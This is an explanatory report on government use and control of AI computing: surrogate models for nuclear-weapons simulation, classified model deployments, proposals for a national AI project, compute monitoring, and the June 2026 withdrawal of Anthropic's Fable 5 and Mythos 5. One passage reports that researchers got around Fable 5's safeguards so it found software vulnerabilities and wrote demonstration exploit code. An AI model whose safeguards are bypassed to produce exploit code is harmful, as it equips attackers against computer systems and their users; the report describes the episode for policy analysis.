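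That is more than 130 times faster, not counting the time needed to train the network. With only 1,000 designs, the surrogate would take 3.8 days and the exact simulation 5.9, so using the surrogate would hardly be worthwhile.

The computing time needed to generate training data can also grow quickly with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues could do so many runs because their simulations were two-dimensional. El Capitan would need about a year and a half to do 92,630 high-resolution runs. A team can reduce this time by training the network mostly on coarse simulations and correcting it with a few high-resolution ones.

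### Outside the tested range

A surrogate can pass every test and still fail on an unfamiliar design. Suppose a simulation gives a component's temperature in flight as 100x² degrees, where x is its speed relative to normal. A team trains the simplest possible surrogate, a straight line, on speeds from 1 to 1.2:

predicted temperature = 100 + 220(x − 1)

At a speed of 1.1, the line gives 122 degrees and the simulation gives 121, an error of less than 1%. At a speed of 2, the line gives 320 and the simulation gives 400. If the component melts at 350 degrees, a designer relying on the surrogate would approve a design that fails. A neural network can fit curves that a straight line can't, but it has no more information about speeds outside its training data. Searching for the best design makes the problem worse, because the search tends to select designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

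Replacing part of a simulation with a surrogate can also save much less time than expected. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) replaced the physics routine that took longest each time it ran in a simulation of a collapsing star, but that routine accounted for only 16.9% of the running time that mattered. Even a surrogate that took no time could have made the whole simulation only 1.2 times faster.

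The surrogate needed 5.8 times less computation per call, but the whole simulation ran no faster. It also soon reached conditions far outside the training data. A check that returned doubtful cases to the exact method sent back at least 96.8% of all cases, and the simulation ran slightly slower than before. One run with this check never crashed, but its density was almost 20% too low after 6,000 steps. These results come from a single program, and a surrogate for a routine that takes up most of the running time could do better.

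A safer method is to correct the surrogate's output with an exact solver. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (Lei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to airflow around shapes unlike those in the training data. The typical squared error was more than a million times smaller than with the surrogate alone, and a design search ran 17.3 times faster than with conventional simulation. For weapons work, where a wrong answer has serious consequences, a speedup of that size is a more realistic expectation than 4,400-fold.

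The exact simulation can be wrong too, and a surrogate trained on it will copy its errors. Livermore can check its fusion models by experiment. Its AI-assisted model gave the December 2022 laser shot a 50.2% chance of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the previous record shot, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. The shot's success is encouraging, but one success can't show that 50% was the right figure. Models of a complete nuclear weapon can be checked only against old test records and experiments on parts, because there are no new explosions.

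### From months to minutes?

Los Alamos is due to get two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for open science. The Energy Department first announced them in October 2025. Mission should be fully deployed in 2027 and Vision in 2028, according to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026).

Brandon Williams runs the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. He said in a department statement that the machines would help scientists cut discovery time "from months to minutes". Neither machine is finished, so this is an aim. Cutting one month to ten minutes would be a 4,320-fold speedup, close to the best result that Gonzales and colleagues got. Such a speedup is plausible for a single calculation, but a new warhead also needs experiments, manufacturing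 and review, which computers shorten much less.

The best public evidence so far is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Engineers used AI on El Capitan and Los Alamos's Venado to design it, and they 3D-printed parts of it. In May 2026 they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA (2026) says it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing.

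NNSA didn't say in its announcement which earlier project it used for comparison, or how much of the gain came from AI rather than 3D printing. A vehicle that carries sensors is also much easier to make than a warhead. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), NNSA chief Williams nevertheless presents the vehicle as a model for designing new weapons quickly. He argues that this ability would discourage rivals from introducing new weapons, but it could equally lead them to speed up their own programmes. Williams wants to use AI to design weapons, but says the decision to launch them remains the president's alone.

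### Commercial models on secret machines

According to Vox, OpenAI staff brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and under armed escort. The laboratory installed the model on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network by August. Scientists at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that they planned to use it to study problems including how plutonium ages.

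Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each about as fast as an H100, so it has less than 0.2% of the computing power of Colossus 2. That is far too little to train a frontier model but plenty to run one for a few thousand scientists. Moving Venado to a secret network cut off some civilian research projects.

The secret network has no connection to the internet. This protects the data, but the laboratory can't simply download a better model when one comes out. OpenAI also can't watch for misuse as it does with its public service. Instead, it promises to review selected uses in advance, with safety advice from staff with security clearances.

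A secure cloud could make such models available at more sites. In June 2026 NNSA opened one with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data, which covers secret information about nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026). It was the first cloud approved to process such data across the agency. It links laboratories and factories, and will host NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission.

### The Pentagon's own supercomputers

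The Defense Department has a separate supercomputing programme for its scientists and engineers, the High Performance Computing Modernization Program. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Hybrid High Performance Computing*, the programme can't easily add capacity when demand rises, and its users wait longer for new chips, because it depends on its own fixed machines.

In 2026 the programme gave Parallel Works, a Chicago software company, a contract to connect its centres with commercial clouds. The contract followed an 18-month trial, Executive Gov reports. Researchers can use one interface to send jobs to a military supercomputer or to the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. According to Parallel Works, the first major user was the Naval Research Laboratory, for weather forecasting.

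The link is approved for sensitive but unclassified work, so it can't be used for secret data. Even that approval took nearly three years, according to the chief executive of Parallel Works in insideHPC's *Parallel Works Unveils ACTIVATE Security Platform, Achieves DoD IL5 Provisional Authorization* (2025). At the recent growth rate, the compute used to train frontier models grows more than 100-fold in three years.

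Some military institutions have bought their own small machines. In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School in California launched an Nvidia system with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips for research on weather, cybersecurity and disaster response (Edwards, 2026, *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*). It has roughly the computing power of 165 H100s, which is far less than El Capitan has but enough for many defence AI tasks.

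### Which jobs need a supercomputer?

| Job | Best place for it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training specialised models | Government supercomputer | Data, cleared experts |
| Adapting existing models | Secure cloud or small local cluster | Secrets stored in the model |
| Running models for staff | Secure cloud or classified machine | Separate networks, slow approval |
| Running models in the field | Local device | Power, memory, testing |

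Government supercomputers are well suited to training AI models on data from secret simulations, because the data never has to leave the machine. The people who build these models also need security clearances, which few AI specialists have. El Capitan is too slow to train a large language model the size of Grok 4 within a useful time, so the laboratories use language models that companies have already trained.

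*Adapting* a model takes much less computing power. At Livermore, a team further trained an open-source language model on the manuals for one of the laboratory's simulation programs. A designer gave it a hand-drawn sketch of a fusion capsule and a request in plain English. It prepared the input files, ran thousands of simulations and proposed a new design, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Suppose another team trains a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of internal documents, or about 1.5 million pages:

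6 × 70×10^9 × 10^9 = 4.2×10^20 FLOP

The Naval Postgraduate School's machine could do that in under two hours at 40% utilisation. Secrecy is the harder problem, because a model can repeat parts of its training text. A model trained on secret documents therefore needs the same protection as the documents, and every user needs clearance for all of them. A team can avoid this by keeping the documents in a separate database and letting the model read only those the user is allowed to see.

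*Running* a model for office staff doesn't require a national supercomputer either. If 100,000 people each used 20,000 tokens a day on a model with 100 billion parameters, they would need 4×10^20 FLOP a day. At 10% utilisation, about 50 H100s could supply that if use were spread evenly over the day, and perhaps 150 if everyone worked the same eight hours. Agents would need many more. A cloud suits this work better than a supercomputer with a job queue. Since 2022, the Pentagon has had a contract worth up to $9 billion to buy cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle at every level of secrecy. But each network needs its own hardware, so users on the secret network can't use idle chips on the unclassified one.

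Supercomputers can help develop AI models for drones and vehicles by generating simulated training data or by training a large model that engineers distil into a small one. A drone or vehicle has to carry its model because jamming may cut its radio link in the field. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, and on a small device that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory, it can generate at most 25 tokens a second. A model that only recognises objects in images can be far smaller.

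Testing is the biggest limit on field systems. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a team needs about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. The team can run most of them in simulation, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation, and an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody simulated.

### China, France and Britain

Other nuclear powers publish less than the United States, so any comparison is rough. France ended nuclear testing in 1996 and replaced it with a programme called *Simulation*. Its atomic energy commission, the CEA, runs the programme's computers. One of them, EXA1-HE, scored about 90 petaflops on the TOP500's test, or 5% of El Capitan's result. In 2025 the French government agreed to buy the part of the technology company Atos that builds such machines, to keep control of its supplier. The same year, the defence ministry's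 AI agency opened Asgard, a classified supercomputer near Paris built specifically for AI. France has therefore separated weapons simulation from general military AI more clearly than the American laboratories have.

Britain last tested a nuclear weapon in 1991. In 2020 its Atomic Weapons Establishment announced a supercomputer, Vulcan, designed for about 7 petaflops, or 0.4% of El Capitan's score. Britain needs less computing power partly because it shares nuclear research with the United States under a 1958 treaty and some experimental facilities with France.

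China, which stopped nuclear testing in 1996, is the hardest country to assess because its main weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, says little in public about its computers. Chinese scientists do use the same methods. *Predictive Hydrodynamic Simulations for Laser Direct-drive Implosion Experiments via Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by a group that includes researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a surrogate model that predicts the results of experiments at the SG-II laser facility. The paper is open research on fusion energy and isn't evidence of weapons work. For language models, China's armed forces also seem to rely on companies. Reuters found a dozen military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, an army can run its models on a secret network without asking the company.

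### The blacklisted centres

The United States has put seven of China's national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which also restricts sales to Huawei. In 2015 it listed the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, along with the military university that had built their Tianhe machines with American processors. The Commerce Department said it believed the machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities". In 2021 it added three chip companies and the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou for helping to build supercomputers used by China's military. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said such machines were vital for developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

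The department published little evidence about particular projects, and outsiders can rarely tell what a supercomputer is being used for. The same airflow equations apply to airliners and missiles. The radiation equations that Gonzales and colleagues worked on are used in reactor design, medical imaging and astrophysics. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction*, a set of slides by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues at Livermore (2023), lists weapons stewardship, clean energy and basic science together as uses of fusion ignition.

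A machine's published research can also mislead people about its purpose. Before El Capitan moved to the classified network, scientists used it for a tsunami warning system that won a major computing prize. Anyone who judged the machine by that work would have missed its main purpose. China could move a machine to secret work in the same way, and only the job records would show it. The American government therefore has to base export controls on who owns and uses a centre, which inevitably also affects civilian scientists there.

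Blacklisting delayed some Chinese machines but did not stop them. The Guangzhou centre had planned to upgrade Tianhe-2 with Intel chips but had to wait about two years for Chinese replacements. In 2016 the Wuxi centre took first place on the TOP500 with a machine built on Chinese processors. The current leader, LineShine, is at the Shenzhen centre, five years after the United States blacklisted that centre.

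Faster chips probably matter less to China's nuclear weapons programme than test data for checking its simulations. American laboratories could design most of the current US arsenal on computers slower than a modern phone because they could test the weapons. China carried out only about 45 nuclear tests, so it has much less evidence of whether its simulations are right, particularly for new designs.

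## Could a government build the most advanced AI itself?

The US government could afford to, but only by spending many times what it now puts into AI research. Federal commitments to the Genesis Mission come to about $5 billion. At about $40,000 each, that would buy at most 125,000 of Nvidia's recent chips, with nothing left for buildings, power or networks. Colossus 2 gives a better idea of the full price. Its estimated cost and computing power in August give:

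$35.8 billion ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ $32,500 per H100-equivalent

$5 billion ÷ $32,500 ≈ 154,000 H100-equivalents

That is about a tenth of what Colossus 2 had by November, but enough to train a model of Grok 4's size in about three months. If the machine took two years to build, however, frontier training runs would have grown 25-fold by then.

At the rate OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026, $5 billion would last about five weeks. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to Epoch AI. The whole industry invests nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, or about $5 billion every two days.

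### A project on the scale of Apollo

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a project could train. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend as large a share of GDP as it had on earlier projects. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to $122 billion a year in 2025, and the Apollo programme took 0.8%, or $244 billion.

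Suppose the government spends at Apollo's peak rate for three years. Berg and Ho assume that 80% of the money goes on hardware and that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $780 billion of hardware at first-year prices

Each dollar spent on H100s buys 2.2×10^10 operations a second at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits. At 40% utilisation, a run of 100 days (8.64×10^6 seconds) comes to:

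780×10^9 × 2.2×10^10 × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 1.2×10^29 FLOP

A second estimate, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3×10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and about two years ahead of the trend.

Their figure for chips now looks easy to reach, since Nvidia alone was expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. But companies' AI investment is approaching 3% of US GDP, nearly four times Apollo's peak share, so a project with Apollo's budget would no longer dwarf private spending. Much of its advantage would have to come from pooling compute. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or roughly a year's growth.

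Their estimate for electricity looks too low. They calculated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. Colossus 2's computing equipment needed about 860 watts per H100-equivalent in August. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 23 gigawatts. Newer chips would reduce the total, but probably not by the two-thirds needed to bring it down to 7.4.

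Some delays have little to do with money. A project that skipped the usual smaller test runs could waste its biggest run on a mistake. A war over Taiwan might also persuade the US government to start a national project and cut off its supply of chips at the same time.

### A shared international laboratory

Several researchers have proposed that countries build advanced AI together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a plan by Haydn Belfield in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly develop frontier AI. An international agency would inspect AI projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and a separate treaty would control the spread of advanced chips.

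Other proposals differ in how much the shared laboratory would do. In 2023 Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues suggested several possible institutions, including one that would give safety researchers access to large amounts of compute and to companies' models. The same year, another group proposed a consortium called MAGIC, the only organisation in the world that would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Giving safety researchers this access requires only money and cooperation from companies, whereas MAGIC requires every major power to stop its own developers and trust that the others have done the same.

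CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model for a shared project, but its annual budget of roughly $1.5 billion would buy only about 46,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as one El Capitan. The European Union's planned AI gigafactories are closer to the necessary size. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports plans for four or five sites with about 100,000 processors each. If all five used chips as fast as Nvidia's B200, they would have about three-quarters of Colossus 2's computing power in November 2026. They would still be separate machines, run by different groups for many users.

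### Arguments for and against a government project

Security is the most common argument for a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If a rival can steal a model's weights, it gets the result of the training run without paying for the chips. A government laboratory could require security clearances and keep its machines off the internet. That would help but not guarantee security, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project.

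A public project could also use a large share of its compute for unprofitable work, such as safety research or developing medicines for diseases that mainly affect poor countries. Pooling would help here too, because companies now repeat many of one another's experiments in secret.

However, pooling would remove the competition that has corrected companies' mistakes. If Washington had put the country's chips under OpenAI's management in early 2025, Anthropic might never have pulled ahead in coding with less compute. A single project would also give whoever controlled it enormous power. Officials could keep the best model for the government's use, and outsiders would have no comparable system for checking its claims.

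A government would also have trouble hiring researchers. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts research staff at a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and government pay scales can't match what companies offer. Many of the best researchers in American laboratories are foreign citizens, who would struggle to get security clearances. The paper cites a Stanford University finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

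A national project meant to win the AI race could also speed it up. China would probably respond with its own project, and both governments would have less reason to delay a model that failed a safety test. This objection is stronger if the two sides are close, because a country with a long lead has time to be careful.

In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start seriously considering an AI Manhattan Project in about 2026 or 2027. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his technical assumptions believable but argues that they don't have to lead to a government takeover. As of December 2026, the United States has instead tried to influence the companies that own the chips.

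### Contracts, land and emergency powers

A government can attach conditions to what it buys, though AI companies depend on its contracts less than most defence suppliers do. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is less than 1% of the $30 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by spring 2026.

A government can put more pressure on a company by cutting off business with it. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans. Such a label can also drive away defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

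The government also owns land and has some control over how quickly companies can build on it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal sites available. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, including land at Oak Ridge. Technology companies welcomed the promise in Trump's AI Action Plan to cut red tape, according to Just Security.

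A company that rented out a data centre's 1.1 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each would earn about $1.6 billion a month. A government that helped such a site open six months sooner could reasonably ask for better security or a share of the computing time in return. But a federal permit doesn't provide chips or a grid connection, and many local residents object to data centres. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an American survey in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months.

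In an emergency, the president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. Berg and Ho note that the government used it more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government could demand that Nvidia deliver to a national project before Microsoft, or that a turbine maker supply the project's power plant first. This would change who gets the chips much more than how many exist, because the law can't make a factory in Taiwan produce more.

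### Early access to models

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, by agreement with the developers. The United States has relied on similar agreements since 2024. President Biden had also ordered developers to share safety test results, but Trump cancelled the order within hours of taking office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*).

Trump's administration changed course after Anthropic showed in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It told security agencies to build a secret test of models' hacking abilities and set up a voluntary system for examining models up to 30 days before release (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*; Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

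### How the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models

Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much stronger step. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Mythos 5, to selected organisations. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that this let the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating one.

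At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

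The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS had been using such letters more often, including for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used the models through other companies' clouds lost access too.

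The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the flaw made Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A White House official called export controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a flaw like this, hardly any company could release a new one.

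Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June it let a small group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, with tighter safeguards on Fable. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security procedures for these and future models and to report malicious use. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

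Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to judge how serious the flaw was. But the order was badly matched to the danger the government described. It didn't restrict American users, who could have exploited the same flaw. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the withdrawal also hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems.

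### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis was also uncertain. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Copying a model's weights onto a foreigner's computer would fit that description fairly well. But as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an ordinary user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights.

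Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's position strained. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, which is how Chinese companies were able to rent chips abroad. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model by distilling it. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on their computers, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as releasing the source code.

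The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals. A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Anthropic had its models back a week later, so the episode ended before any court had ruled on whether the department had the power it used.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The order called the process voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government was by then deciding which standards a model must meet, who could use it first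 and when it could be released to the public.

The think tank often criticizes Trump, but some of his usual allies on technology agree with it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted that the June order would lead to involuntary licensing, and cites the two cases as proof.

However, OpenAI agreed to the delay, and the government let both companies release their models within weeks. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, sees the Anthropic order as a possibly clumsy response to a security concern. In *The Anthropic episode*, he rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately using a "kill switch" against Europe.

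In practice, the arrangement works like licensing for any company that thinks a refusal would bring an order like Anthropic's. Unlike an ordinary licensing law, it has no published standards and gives companies no way to appeal. The administration reportedly completed its rules in August but kept them secret. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing to see them, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Without published rules, a president could delay a political opponent's company and approve a friend's, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

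Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block a dangerous model through a fair process set out in law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also calls for a standard way to assess risks and choose a proportionate response. If one safeguard had a flaw, the government could require the company to block a type of request while it repaired the safeguard.

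### Watching the chips

The June order dealt with a model that Anthropic had already trained and released. Many researchers also want governments to track chips, so that they can spot a dangerous training run before it finishes. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but a large training run is detectable because it needs buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can also count the computing operations in a run and stop some buyers from getting the chips, as Ansari explains. Because so few firms make advanced chips, a government can track most of the chips from the factory.

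Existing rules rely on companies to report their own compute. The EU requires this for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Biden's cancelled order also covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

Independent inspectors could check those reports by accounting for every hour of chip time. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days, and inspectors confirm what 95% of that time was used for:

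100,000 × 24 × 90 × 0.05 = 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours

At 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 1.5×10^25 FLOP of training, well above the EU's threshold. Inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the time to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests ways to make this easier. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the calculations in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve users but the groups couldn't exchange enough data to train a large model together. Neither method is ready for use against a government determined to cheat. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now if governments let them in.

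A meter built into each chip would need less access. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 circuits spread across the chip would let it work only while it had a valid licence. They would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. But the meters could take 18 months to four years to develop, and enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. By then, in the early 2030s, China might be able to make advanced chips without foreign machines and could leave the meters out.

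Ansari assessed 20 such methods and found that the ones most useful for checking compliance with a treaty were also the least developed. One classifier could recognise AI training in data-centre records with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take only about 4×10^24 in three years, below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI also expects the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP to rise from about 30 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 by 2030. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep catching the same abilities, but raise it to keep the number of models manageable. A compute threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which models to test first than for deciding which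 ones are safe.

### Countries without leading chip plants or AI companies

Most countries cannot make the best chips or give orders to the companies that train the best models. The June withdrawal affected these countries, including allies, without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 paper by two specialists at the University of Surrey, examines what such countries could secure for themselves.

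The paper concludes that they cannot keep pace with the leaders in training models. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, yet it still relies on American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China. About 70% of the national projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

The paper recommends cheaper kinds of independence. Its costs are rough estimates.

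| What a country can secure | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Its own machines for running models in government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Another country cutting off access |
| Legal control over data and the right to inspect AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Neglect by large companies |
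| Experts who can test and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Reliance on companies' claims |

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. If a government spent half of a $100 million budget on chips at $40,000 each, it could buy 1,250 chips and run 19 copies. That would be enough for essential government work, though not for a whole economy.

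The government would also have to store the weights itself, because if it used Kimi K3 through a foreign cloud, the provider or the provider's government could cut off access. In July 2026 there were reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, so even a freely published model may not stay easy to get. A stored copy would keep working but become outdated, and in the British and American tests Kimi K3 was already well behind the best closed models at hacking. The paper therefore treats a national system as a backup and advises governments to use at least two outside suppliers as well.

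Britain has strong researchers, a respected testing institute and £2 billion for public computing, but these did not prevent the June order from cutting off British users. The paper argues that countries like Britain should negotiate guarantees of access, with published rules and advance warning.

Such guarantees may not be convincing. The paper compares AI to satellite navigation, where Europe built its own Galileo system partly because the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis, despite decades of alliance. Galileo's satellites last for more than a decade, but a frontier model falls behind within months, so a country that wanted the same independence in AI would have to keep paying for new models.
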